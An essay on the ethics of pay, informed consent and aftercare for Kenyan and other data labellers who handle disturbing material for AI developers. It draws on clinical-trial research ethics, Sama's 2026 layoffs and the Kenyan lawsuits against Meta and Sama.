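The €100 limit has little bearing on wages, however. Al and colleagues apply it only to incentives, meaning money on top of compensation for a participant's time and burdens. Extra pay for reading about abuse is compensation for a burden, so the limit would not cover it. They also agree that compensation can be exploitatively low. They think taking part in research differs from a job partly because it requires no skill, but labelling does require skill.

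The worry about people acting against their values still applies to data work, but the better remedy is to let workers refuse certain subjects. Dropout rates would be a poor warning sign, because workers who hate the job may stay if they can't afford to leave.

### What happened when researchers offered more money

In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) tested these worries in two real American trials. One compared ways of helping people with depression to stop smoking, and the other tried to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly varied how much they offered each person to join.

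| Trial | Payment offered | People who got the offer | Share who agreed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $0 | 216 | 21.8% |
| Smoking | $200 | 217 | 35.9% |
| Smoking | $500 | 221 | 47.1% |
| Walking | $0 | 216 | 45.4% |
| Walking | $100 | 212 | 48.1% |
| Walking | $300 | 214 | 43.0% |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial but made no significant difference in the walking trial. To look for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues asked people to rate the trial's risk on a 10-point scale. If money makes people disregard danger, the risk they perceive should deter them less when they are paid more. The researchers found no evidence of this in either trial. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how risky they thought the trial was or how well they understood it. The researchers found no evidence that money swayed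 poorer people more than richer ones.

Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, object that the conclusion depends on how much distortion counts as undue. Halpern and colleagues set the threshold at an odds ratio of 2. Suppose that, without payment, 40% of people who see little risk enrol, compared with 25% of those who see a high risk. The odds of enrolling are 0.67 and 0.33, which differ by a factor of 2, so a payment that removed this difference would count as undue inducement. But if 26% of those who see a high risk enrolled without payment, removing the difference wouldn't count.

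The threshold is arbitrary, but it probably didn't determine the result. The confidence intervals for undue inducement had upper limits of 1.15 and 0.99, so a much stricter threshold would have led to the same conclusion.

Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, such as mealworms and crickets. Some first chose between a video that encouraged them to do it and one that discouraged them. The higher payment raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81% to 89%, so money affected which information people looked for.

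After the students had decided, Ambuehl made them look at, touch and smell the insects, then asked for the lowest payment they would now accept. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth at $30. A second calculation allowed for the chance that the payment itself had changed what students asked for, and there the higher payment increased both gains and losses.

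Even then, Ambuehl found no case for a cap on payments. A cap makes sense only if raising the payment can turn a deal that does more good than harm into one that does more harm than good. He never found this, however heavily he weighted the losses. He got the same result in an experiment in which 406 people could earn €20 to €80 by risking a loss of €100, including when the loss came three months later.

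### From American patients to Kenyan workers

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few hundred dollars usually clouds people's judgement, but much weaker evidence about safety labelling. One of the researchers on the smoking and walking trials told Medical Xpress (2021) that both trials tested lower-risk treatments, and that payment might work differently with riskier ones. A single payment to an American patient also differs from a wage that covers a family's rent every month. Halpern and colleagues studied the decision to join, whereas a labeller's most important decision may be whether to stay once the work gives them nightmares.

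The finding about income is encouraging. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. Payment may therefore remove obstacles to taking part. But these findings may not apply to a data worker in Nairobi, who may have fewer alternatives than even poor American patients.

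The study by Chi and colleagues comes closer. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, deliberately infected 161 healthy adults with malaria, monitored them and treated those who fell ill. Volunteers earned 2,000 shillings (about $20) for each day they stayed, up to 25 days. A full stay paid about $500, roughly two months' wages for a junior labeller on Sama's OpenAI project.

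Chi and colleagues interviewed 37 of the volunteers, along with staff and community leaders. Money was one of the volunteers' main reasons for joining, but they also considered the risks. They trusted the research institute, knew malaria as a treatable illness and had to pass a quiz about the study. Up to 18 months later, none said they regretted taking part.

The way the researchers paid volunteers caused more trouble than the amount. Volunteers who developed malaria were treated and sent home, which ended their daily payments. One woman said others urged her to "persevere" and not report her symptoms because only a few days remained. She reported them anyway, and frequent blood tests would have revealed any hidden infection before long. Volunteers also worried about things the researchers hadn't foreseen, such as whether the injection might contain HIV.

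No blood test can reveal the insomnia or panic attacks that a labeller hides. These harms are also less familiar than malaria and may be harder to treat. The Kilifi study gives some reassurance that poor people can make a considered decision about a well-paid risk, but it also shows that paying people only while they stay can encourage them to hide harm.

### A monthly bonus for explicit material

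Sama's bonus of about $70 a month was attractive to labellers on a low salary, and some of them became ill, but we lack evidence that the money distorted their judgement. Several workers said that nobody had properly told them what the job involved. If so, they misjudged the risk because they lacked information, and a smaller bonus wouldn't have helped.

A bonus can even serve as a warning if applicants hear about it before they accept the job. Applicants who learn that a job pays extra for explicit content may ask what the content is.

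The bonus is easier to criticise for its effect on workers who had already started. Someone with nightmares would lose the extra money by moving to safer labelling, much as the malaria volunteers lost money by reporting symptoms. This gave workers a reason to stay too long and say nothing. Withdrawing extra pay for work they no longer did wasn't coercion, because it didn't threaten their ordinary salary. But the bonus was badly designed for a job in which early signs of illness matter.

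### Paying more without drawing in the wrong people

Chi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which offering too little is exploitative and offering too much is undue inducement. Many people seem to share both concerns. In the *Payment in challenge studies* survey in Britain, 72% of the public agreed that large payments could impair volunteers' judgement, yet 92% thought that pay should reflect the risk and that volunteers who came to harm should get more. Only 28% of the experts agreed with paying for risk in this way.

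A made-up example shows how both concerns can be right. Three workers consider a job labelling disturbing text. The harm would be equivalent to losing $50 a month for the first, $100 for the second and $200 for the third. Each accepts if the bonus exceeds the harm they expect. The table shows how much each would gain or lose.

| Monthly bonus | Workers' estimate of the harm | Harm of $50 | Harm of $100 | Harm of $200 |
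|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Half the true cost | +$20 | −$30 | Declines |
| $110 | Half the true cost | +$60 | +$10 | −$90 |
| $110 | Correct | +$60 | +$10 | Declines |
| $110, and safeguards halve the harm | Half the true cost | +$85 | +$60 | +$10 |

Raising the bonus from $70 to $110 makes the job worthwhile for the second worker but also attracts the third, who loses more than anyone did at $70. Cutting it back would protect the third worker but leave the other two worse off. Accurate information about the harm protects the third worker while leaving the others with the higher pay. Reducing the harm also helps, even if workers continue to underestimate it.

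The example supports reducing the risk first and then paying well. This fits Emanuel's view that generous payment is no longer a concern once the remaining risk is reasonable. In practice, a firm can't know that it has halved the harm until someone measures workers' health, so it would need to keep checking.

A firm could also pay the same for safe and disturbing tasks. Anyone who then chose to label descriptions of abuse would have a reason other than extra money. Equal pay seems unfair to people who take on the harder work, but the firm could compensate them with time, for instance by paying eight hours' wages for six hours of disturbing material, which would also reduce their exposure. If too few people volunteered, the client would have to improve the terms or have people label fewer items.

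Work on the most disturbing material doesn't necessarily pay the most. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), the doctoral student Zach Robertson recalls earning $100 an hour for writing difficult logic questions to test ChatGPT. He had read that some contractors abroad got $1 to $2. Skill and location explain much of this gap. But people Robertson's team interviewed said that a disturbing project can still be the best-paid one available to an annotator with few choices.

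The most direct way to keep workers from hiding symptoms is to let them move to other work without losing income. Sama could have continued the bonus for three months after someone moved, at a cost of about $210 per person. Even if all three dozen or so labellers had moved at once, this would have cost about $7,600, or 5% of what OpenAI paid Sama. Some workers might exaggerate their distress to get easier work at the higher rate, but that seems a small problem compared with people hiding an illness until it becomes severe.

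Guaranteed work at the same pay would also help with the personal risks that Largent and Lynch describe. A survivor of abuse could turn down sexual material without giving a reason and would have much less to gain by concealing her history.

### Jobs that turned out to be something else

Consent isn't valid under any of these payment schemes if workers don't know what they are agreeing to. Some employers in Kenya hired content moderators under titles such as "customer representative", and workers in the United States have made similar complaints. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the Guardian's interview with Rachael Sawyer, who started rating Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic in March 2024. She said that neither her job title, "generalist rater", nor the job description mentioned content moderation, and that nobody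 warned her or asked her to sign a consent form.

Sawyer had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes, and described anxiety and panic attacks. According to The Nation (2025), her project trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, many times what labellers in Nairobi earned. This is one worker's account, but it suggests that higher pay and an American employer don't guarantee an honest job description.

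Platform workers can encounter disturbing material during ordinary work. Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation, told Robertson's team about someone who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without guidance. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Most wrote prompts or judged chatbots' answers, and some also had to pick out violent or otherwise sensitive answers. A job title such as "AI trainer" could cover work on both grammar exercises and descriptions of torture.

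A job can also get worse after workers accept an accurate description of it. The passages OpenAI sent to Nairobi reportedly grew longer, and Sama said that OpenAI later added categories of illegal images. Active learning can greatly increase the share of harmful text in a batch even if the job description stays the same. Workers' initial consent may therefore not cover the material they receive months later.

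### How task designers warn workers

Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people, 16 in industry and 7 at universities, who decide what platform workers learn about a task before accepting it. The interviewees had no shared standard for what counts as a warning. One thought an honest task description was enough. Another mentioned possible "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was, and a third warned workers that they might experience fear and depression. Some put words such as "toxicity" among the search keywords, where a worker could easily miss them.

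Many designers feared that clear warnings would spoil the data. People who know that a task is about bias might look for it everywhere, and those most upset by a subject might stay away. One designer hid the subject by asking for opinions about a computer system. Another wanted workers' raw reactions, so did not use the platform's filter for people willing to see sensitive material.

These concerns are reasonable in a psychology experiment but have less force in safety labelling. A labeller has to know the categories to apply them, and a red-teamer has to know that the aim is to produce harmful output. Telling them a day earlier is unlikely to change the labels much. Warnings do change who accepts the work, which could bias the labels where judgements differ between groups. But a client could correct this by recruiting more widely or paying more, instead of recruiting people who would have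 refused if warned.

Poor disclosure may also produce bad data. One designer noticed that workers who hadn't been adequately warned gave more short, vague answers. Others thought that a reputation for honesty attracted careful workers. These are only impressions, so it isn't clear how often good disclosure improves the data enough to cover its cost.

Designers faced little outside pressure to disclose more. One said there would be "no consequences" for ignoring the company's guidelines. Only one described a department that checked every task before launch. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for human subjects.

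Feedback from workers was unreliable too. One designer stopped asking for it, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another noticed that the platform showed its feedback form only to people who finished the task, so those who left because the material upset them never saw it.

The designers were describing their own conduct, and people who volunteer for an interview about sensitive tasks may be more careful than average. Large outsourcing firms could do better, because they can train staff in person, or worse, because they have quotas to meet.

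### What valid disclosure would contain

Robertson's team recommends telling workers about the nature of an assignment at the start. For a labelling or red-teaming job, this should happen before applicants give up other work, because someone who has already resigned can't easily walk away. The employer would need to tell them:

- which subjects the material covers, including the worst grade of severity, and whether it consists of text, images or video
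- roughly what share of items will be disturbing, how many each person handles in a shift and for how many months
- for red-teaming, that they will have to write harmful material themselves, which roles they may have to play and how long a conversation can continue
- which symptoms people in similar work have reported, and that nobody has measured how common these are among AI labellers
- what happens to their salary, bonus, ratings and chance of renewal if they skip an item, refuse a subject or leave the project
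- whom they can talk to about the work, despite any confidentiality agreement, and how to get help

Clients already have much of this information. OpenAI, for example, gave its labellers written categories and grades of severity, which a recruiter could have shown to applicants. Where a client can't predict the material, it should say so and promise to tell workers when it knows more.

A long form doesn't guarantee that people understand it. The malaria researchers in Kilifi used a quiz, but Chi and colleagues concluded that its multiple-choice questions couldn't show how deeply volunteers understood the burdens. They recommend involving former volunteers in explaining the study. A former labeller could tell applicants what the fourth month is like, which a manager may not know. Applicants could also try a short paid sample, starting with mild items and stopping whenever they wanted. The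 sample should exclude the most extreme material, since nobody should have to see it to find out that they don't want the job.

The employer should ask workers for consent again at regular intervals, and whenever the subjects, severity or volume of the material change significantly, because people learn how the work affects them only by doing it. Their consent then means little unless they can decline a task, and many can't afford to decline if they would lose their income or next contract.

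In an office, a worker who declines a task could switch to another queue at the same pay, and managers could leave refusals out of performance scores. On a platform, full pay for leaving a task early would give people a reason to open tasks just to collect the money. The client could instead pay workers for the time already spent and offer them a harmless task of the same length at the same rate.

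## What is owed to workers when the work ends

A labeller can understand the job, agree to it freely and still be ill after leaving it. By then the client has its labels, and the worker no longer has a manager to ask for an easier task or a company counsellor to talk to. Sponsors of medical research have several duties to participants after their participation ends, and the reasons for those duties help show which ones also apply to data work.

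### What sponsors owe after a trial

A patient whose illness is controlled by a trial drug may relapse if the supply stops. The 2024 text of the Declaration of Helsinki therefore requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before the trial starts, continued access for every participant who still needs a treatment that proved beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, a health service or a government can provide that access. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told about the arrangements before they consent.

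This duty rests on non-abandonment, the principle that researchers who have taken charge of part of someone's care shouldn't drop it once they have their data. *Post-trial access practices in conducted clinical trials* traces the duty to beneficence, which requires researchers to safeguard participants' health when they can. It adds that participants must get the treatment for free.

Ethicists use the term "reasonable availability" for the sponsor's duty to supply the resulting product to the host community, including people who never took part in the study. The duty is based on reciprocity, since a community that helped test a drug should be able to use it. According to the article *Declaration of Helsinki*, the access rule added to the Helsinki declaration in 2000 was similarly meant to avoid exploiting poor communities that might be unable to afford a treatment tested on them.

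Injury creates a separate duty to repair the harm. The World Medical Association requires appropriate treatment and compensation for participants harmed by a study. CIOMS more specifically requires sponsors to provide free treatment and rehabilitation for physical, psychological or social harm, and to compensate participants for lost wages where appropriate. Sponsors owe this even if nobody was at fault, and they may not ask participants to waive their right to it.

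Sponsors of clinical trials often fail to plan for participants' access to treatment after the trial ends. *Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* cites an analysis of the European Union's trial register, in which 54% of trials in high-income countries and 38% of those in poorer countries had no such plan. Sponsors may plan less in rich countries because patients there can usually get care elsewhere. *Globalization in clinical drug development for sickle cell disease* found a clear commitment to post-trial access in only one of the trials it listed, and reported no known attempt to enforce reasonable availability in poorer countries. A code for data work that copied these rules without setting money aside would probably do no better.

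### Treatment for an injury that appears later

For a labeller, the closest equivalent to a trial drug is counselling that began during the job. If the contract ends when a worker is halfway through treatment for panic attacks, stopping the sessions abandons the worker in much the same sense as stopping a trial participant's drug would. *Investigation of post-trial access views among study participants and stakeholders* makes the related point that a participant's care involves more than the drug. But the duty to continue treatment covers only workers who were already getting help, and many labellers say they got little or none.

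Compensation for injury is a much better fit. It depends on harm, not on whether the worker counts as a research participant or whether the job was otherwise a good one. Labellers take a risk for other people's benefit, as healthy trial volunteers do. Many countries already pay employees injured in industrial accidents, regardless of who was to blame.

Timing is the main difficulty. PTSD can take six months or more to develop fully, so a worker may feel well on the last day and fall ill after the company's support has ended.

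The cause of a worker's symptoms can also be hard to establish, since losing the job can itself bring on depression. A fund could therefore pay for therapy for anyone who did a minimum amount of disturbing work and now has symptoms, without asking what caused them. It could require a clinician's opinion on the cause before replacing lost wages, because that costs more and gives people a stronger reason to exaggerate.

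Regular health checks would catch some illnesses that appear late and begin to show how often labelling makes people ill. But former workers are hard to trace. A 2016 audit of Sama's evidence found that only 32% of the former workers sampled had completed the company's follow-up survey (Vota, 2026, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*). Paying people for each check and keeping the results from employers would help.

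Injured workers may want more than money. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026), a study of Indian safety datasets, draws on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who holds that those responsible for a wrong must acknowledge it and accept that they owe repair as a matter of justice. A no-fault scheme pays faster because nobody has to admit fault, so workers who want OpenAI or Meta to accept responsibility would also need something else, such as a public apology or a court judgment.

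### Sama's layoffs in 2026

An employer's support lasts only as long as the employer does. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi were seeing intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The glasses have a camera and an AI assistant, and the workers labelled recordings to train Meta's models to interpret them. This was annotation for a consumer product, not safety labelling, and nobody had selected the material for being harmful, but people wear the glasses in bedrooms and bathrooms.

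The footage showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Workers could see faces and documents and had no way to flag recordings that seemed to have been made without consent. They found the work distressing, but it paid better than most alternatives and they could have lost their jobs for refusing it. One worker, quoted by Fortune (2026), doubted that the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

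Within weeks, the UK's data protection regulator asked Meta for information, and an American law firm sued on behalf of consumers, alleging false advertising. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating, as HapaKenya (2026) reported. These actions mainly concerned the privacy of the people filmed rather than the health of the workers who had to watch the footage.

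Meta then ended the contract. On 16 April, less than seven weeks after the Swedish report, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. The Next Web reported that they got six days' notice, but according to *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026), the layoffs would take effect at the end of April, about two weeks later. Perhaps some people left earlier than others. Either period is very short for someone with rent to pay.

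Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, but wouldn't say which standards or when it had decided this. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and had received no warning of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker and co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers who had spoken to journalists. He said the standards were "standards of secrecy". HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta was retreating because of the investigations.

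Meta and Wambalo may be describing the same decision if Meta's standards included confidentiality. Poor labelling seems a less likely reason, because a client unhappy with accuracy would normally complain before cancelling, and Sama says Meta didn't. The timing makes a link to the Swedish report plausible, but it isn't enough to tell whether Meta wanted to punish the workers, limit the publicity or stop further leaks.

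Sama promised counselling and "transition assistance" to the people it laid off, TechCabal reported, but did not specify how long either would last. It also said its teams had always had full medical benefits and on-site counselling, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. But workers usually lose their employer's medical cover when they lose the job, and on-site counselling is of little use to people who no longer work at the site.

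Seven months later, Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. The following week, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, described a statement from the Oversight Lab, the human rights organisation that Mercy Mutemi leads, calling for compensation for affected data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than 100 former workers are also seeking accountability for their working conditions, according to Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

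In Sama's liquidation, creditors can claim what the company already owes them, but a former worker who develops PTSD in 2028 will have no employer to ask for treatment. Lawsuits over past harm may also have helped to close the company that would have paid for future care. Any promise of aftercare therefore needs to be backed by money that neither the outsourcing firm nor its creditors can take.

### Notice, severance and the next job

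Research ethics offers little guidance on lost income. Trial participants lose their payments when a study ends, and people don't generally think this wrongs them, because researchers don't expect them to live on the money. Data workers do live on their wages, and they sign leases and enrol children in school because they expect the job to continue. They are owed notice and severance pay because they rely on the job in this way, and because the company can usually tell sooner than they can that it will end.

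One rule from medicine also applies to data work. The international standard for clinical trials requires investigators to tell participants promptly if a trial stops early, and to arrange suitable treatment and follow-up. A sponsor may end a trial, but the people already exposed still need care. Meta was likewise free to stop buying Sama's services, but that doesn't settle what it owed the workers who had spent months watching its customers' private lives.

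Kenyan law sets a low minimum for what employers owe redundant staff. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) explains that employers must give notice or pay in lieu, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each year served. Sama disclosed no details of its severance terms. Vota gives average pay at Sama's delivery centre as about $301 a month including benefits, and average tenure as 25 months in 2020. If those figures still held in 2026, the minimum severance would be about one month's pay per person, or roughly $330,000 for all 1,108 workers.

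In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that employers must prove a job has become unnecessary before making someone redundant, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). The ruling would be little help to Sama's workers, because Sama could point out that the work had ended, and the test doesn't cover the client's reasons for withdrawing it.

Workers in Barcelona had more bargaining power in a similar situation. When the outsourcing firm Telus lost a contract with Meta in 2025, it laid off 2,062 people under a package agreed with the main unions, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A smaller union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination before they lost their jobs. A union agreement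 gives workers a say in what they get, though it doesn't settle whether the client had an acceptable reason to leave.

An outsourcing firm can't give its staff much more warning than its client gives it, unless it keeps paying them after the work stops. The most useful reform would therefore be in the contract between the firm and its client. It could require the client to give 90 days' notice or pay 90 days' wages instead. Paying those wages to Sama's 1,108 workers would have cost about $1 million. The same clause should bind the outsourcing firm, since Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI early.

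The randomised trial at Sama suggests that introducing workers to another employer helps them more than retraining alone. Vota reports that applicants who got training and a job referral earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years. People who had worked at Sama and then left still earned more, though those who left may have been unusually capable.

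A reference might also help, and would cost the firm almost nothing. Someone whose contract gives the job title "customer representative", and whose confidentiality agreement covers the actual tasks, has trouble proving any experience to a new employer. A firm could certify how long and how accurately a worker had labelled images without revealing a client's secrets. References help less when over a thousand people with the same skills look for work at once, and Vota points out that nobody measured what happens then.

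### Local languages and a share of later profits

Applied to data work, reasonable availability would mean a model that works well where the labellers live. Clients have largely met this standard for English text, since English is an official language in Kenya and people there can use ChatGPT. Many communities, by comparison, lack access to drugs that were tested on them. Models that handled Kikuyu or Luo as safely as English would be a real benefit, but the labels made in Nairobi contributed little to such models, so the workers' labelling gives them only a weak claim to that benefit.

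The claim is stronger when a community supplies knowledge of its own language. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds safety datasets with people who have experienced or responded to online abuse. In six 90-minute workshops, 23 contributors wrote prompts for a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts that tests how models respond to hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle also keeps a list of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. A developer that used such material only to improve its English products would give these communities nothing in return.

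Tattle's contributors are mostly social workers, journalists, researchers and activists, many of whom care about the result for its own sake. A labeller who needs the wage may care much more about therapy or severance. A better Hindi model also doesn't help a worker who has nightmares, so a client shouldn't be able to offer it in place of treatment.

Some people would go further and give workers a share of later profits, since a client can use the workers' labels for years. Tattle is still working out what rights contributors should have over a dataset and what would count as a just reward beyond a living wage. The study's lead author helped Tattle develop principles on both questions, so the study is partly an insider's account.

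For ordinary labelling, the case for profit-sharing is weak. Suppose two people each spend a month reading about child abuse, and the client uses one person's labels in a successful product and discards the other's. Both took the same risk, but a royalty would reward only one of them. It would also pay nothing while the developer was losing money, and nobody can say how much of a chatbot's income comes from a particular label. A charge on hours worked is easier to calculate and rises with the exposure that causes the harm.

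### Financing aftercare by the hour

The client should pay for aftercare because it chooses the material, benefits from the labels, and is much more likely than an outsourcing firm to have money in five years. The Declaration of Helsinki allows governments to provide care after a trial, but if labellers had to rely on Kenya's public hospitals, taxpayers in a poorer country would pay part of the cost of an American product.

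The client could add a fixed sum for each hour of disturbing work to its regular payments, and send it directly to an independent fund. The following estimate uses Vota's figures for pay and tenure. The other figures are guesses, which a real fund would replace with local prices and health data:

- Each worker labels disturbing material for 45 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for 25 months, or 4,500 hours in total.
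- Everyone gets four health checks in the two years after leaving, at $25 each.
- Anyone who needs treatment gets 20 therapy sessions at $30 each.
- Anyone too ill to work gets three months' pay, or about $900.
- Running the fund adds 20%.

The table shows the result for three rates of illness. The highest is close to the share of former Facebook moderators with severe PTSD among those Ian Kanyanya assessed for the Kenyan lawsuit. The last column assumes a project as short as OpenAI's, where three dozen people sharing 12,000 hours would have worked about 333 hours each.

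| Need therapy | Too ill to work | Cost per worker | Charge per hour over 25 months | Charge per hour over 333 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | $354 | $0.08 | $1.06 |
| 50% | 15% | $642 | $0.14 | $1.93 |
| 80% | 40% | $1,128 | $0.25 | $3.39 |

For long-term work, even the highest charge would be only 2% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. The share would be larger for short projects, because a health check costs the same after two months as after two years. In the middle case, OpenAI would have paid about $23,000 for three dozen workers, or 15% of what it paid Sama. Fewer people might fall ill after 333 hours of work, but several of OpenAI's labellers say they fell ill. An hourly charge set for long projects would not raise enough from short ones, so clients should also pay the fund a minimum amount per worker.

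Lasting illness could cost more than everything else. If 2% of the workers couldn't work for five years, replacing their full pay would add nearly 10 cents an hour to the charge for long-term work. Nobody knows how long labellers remain at risk, so two years of checks is only a starting point, and the fund's own records would show whether it needed to continue them. The fund should also finish any treatment it has begun.

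An outsourcing firm might try to keep its price down by taking the charge out of wages. For someone who takes home $1.50 an hour, losing 14 cents would be a pay cut of more than 9%, so the charge works only alongside a minimum wage that the firm can't undercut. Clients could also pay more for the worst grades of material, which would give them a reason to let software handle those items.

A shared fund would be especially useful for platform workers. Someone who labels for five platforms may never be able to show which client's material made them ill, but a shared fund would require only a record of their total hours. The United States has used a similar arrangement for coal miners with black lung disease since the 1970s. A tax on each ton of coal pays for benefits when the responsible mining company has gone bankrupt or nobody can identify it. The tax has not covered the costs, so the fund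 has borrowed from the government for most of its history. Whoever set the hourly charge for labelling would therefore need the power to raise it.

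## Legal responsibility along the contracting chain

Clients are unlikely to pay into an aftercare fund unless a law or a contract makes them, because employment law usually places responsibility only on the company that signed the worker's contract. The client may choose the material, write the instructions and decide when the work ends without owing the workers anything directly.

When Meta ended its contract in April 2026, Sama tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The attempt failed, and Sama owed its staff notice and severance even though Meta's decision had led to the layoffs. OpenAI similarly said that Sama was responsible for the pay and mental health of workers on OpenAI's project.

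The general rule is reasonable because a company that uses a cleaning firm shouldn't become the employer of every cleaner, and because workers benefit from knowing who owes them their wages. But it works badly when the client has most of the control and money, and the employer can go out of business, as Sama is doing. Ngugi reports a complaint from Mercy Mutemi's Oversight Lab that workers end up pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits.

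### The claims against Meta, Sama and Majorel

No Kenyan court seems to have ruled on a case involving people who label harmful text for AI. Facebook moderators brought nearly all the litigation, but their cases raise the same question of who is responsible for outsourced workers.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and two Meta companies in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (2026). He also wants an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya*.

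Meta answered that it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland, doesn't trade in Kenya and isn't subject to the Kenyan constitution. In February 2023 a judge of the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused on narrow grounds to remove Meta from the case. Motaung hadn't obtained permission to deliver the court papers abroad, and the judge gave him a chance to correct this.

In March 2023, between 183 and 187 moderators (sources differ) brought a second claim, after Sama decided to stop moderating for Facebook and Meta moved the work to Majorel. The moderators call the redundancies a sham meant to punish them for Motaung's lawsuit, and say Meta told Majorel not to hire them. According to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026), they also allege that moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour while they earned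 about $2.20. The companies deny the claims. Sama says it had to abolish every moderator's job because it was leaving content moderation altogether.

The moderators initially succeeded in court. On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta "owned the job" and was their principal employer, with Sama acting as its agent (Nation, *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*). He reasoned that Meta supplied the digital workspace and set the performance standards (Nairobi Law Monthly, *Blow to Meta as court rules in favour of content moderators*). He stopped the layoffs until the trial and ordered Meta and Sama to provide psychiatric care instead of "wellness counselling".

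Ongaya also distinguished an employer's duties from a workplace owner's, which come under a separate Kenyan law on health and safety. On this reasoning, a company could be responsible for a dangerous digital workspace without employing anyone in it. This would suit data work, because a client may supply both the labelling tool and the disturbing material.

#### Two appeal judgments on the same day

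Ongaya's ruling no longer stands. On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal issued two judgments in the dispute, one against Meta and one largely in its favour.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges dismissed Meta's appeals, so Meta remained a party to both cases. They held that a full trial must determine, as questions of fact, whether Meta does business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators.

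In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the same three judges overturned Ongaya's entire ruling, including the order to provide care. They said he had in effect written a final judgment before anyone had tested the evidence. The companies had argued that he had seen only one medical report, about a case of insomnia. The moderators now have much more medical evidence, including Ian Kanyanya's assessments of 144 claimants.

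The second judgment is easy to miss. Nothias's 2026 overview, for example, reports the finding that Meta was the "true employer" but not that the appeal judges cancelled it. Meta can be sued in Kenya, but no valid ruling currently establishes that it employed or harmed the moderators.

The lawyers' submissions to the appeal court suggest what the trial will be about. Mutemi, who represents the moderators, relied on a 2005 Kenyan case for the principle that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when a worker is harmed. Meta's lawyer replied that the contracts named Sama as the employer and that Meta hadn't signed them. Majorel's lawyer added that a court need not infer a second employer when Sama accepts that it was the employer.

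Majorel's point is reasonable as long as Sama can pay. Now that Sama is in liquidation, a judgment against it alone may be worth very little, so it matters much more whether Meta is also liable. But the moderators still have to prove that Meta controlled their work, because Sama's insolvency doesn't make Meta an employer.

#### Four years without a trial

The case has moved slowly. In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, but it failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". That December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Rulings due on 12 February 2026 were not delivered, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

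In April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about her written evidence, as Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports. The moderators say she misleadingly denied that Meta was involved in hiring and dismissing them. The court also summoned people who had given evidence for Sama and the safety authorities, and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. These decisions were all procedural, and the court still hadn't heard the main claims nearly four years after Motaung sued.

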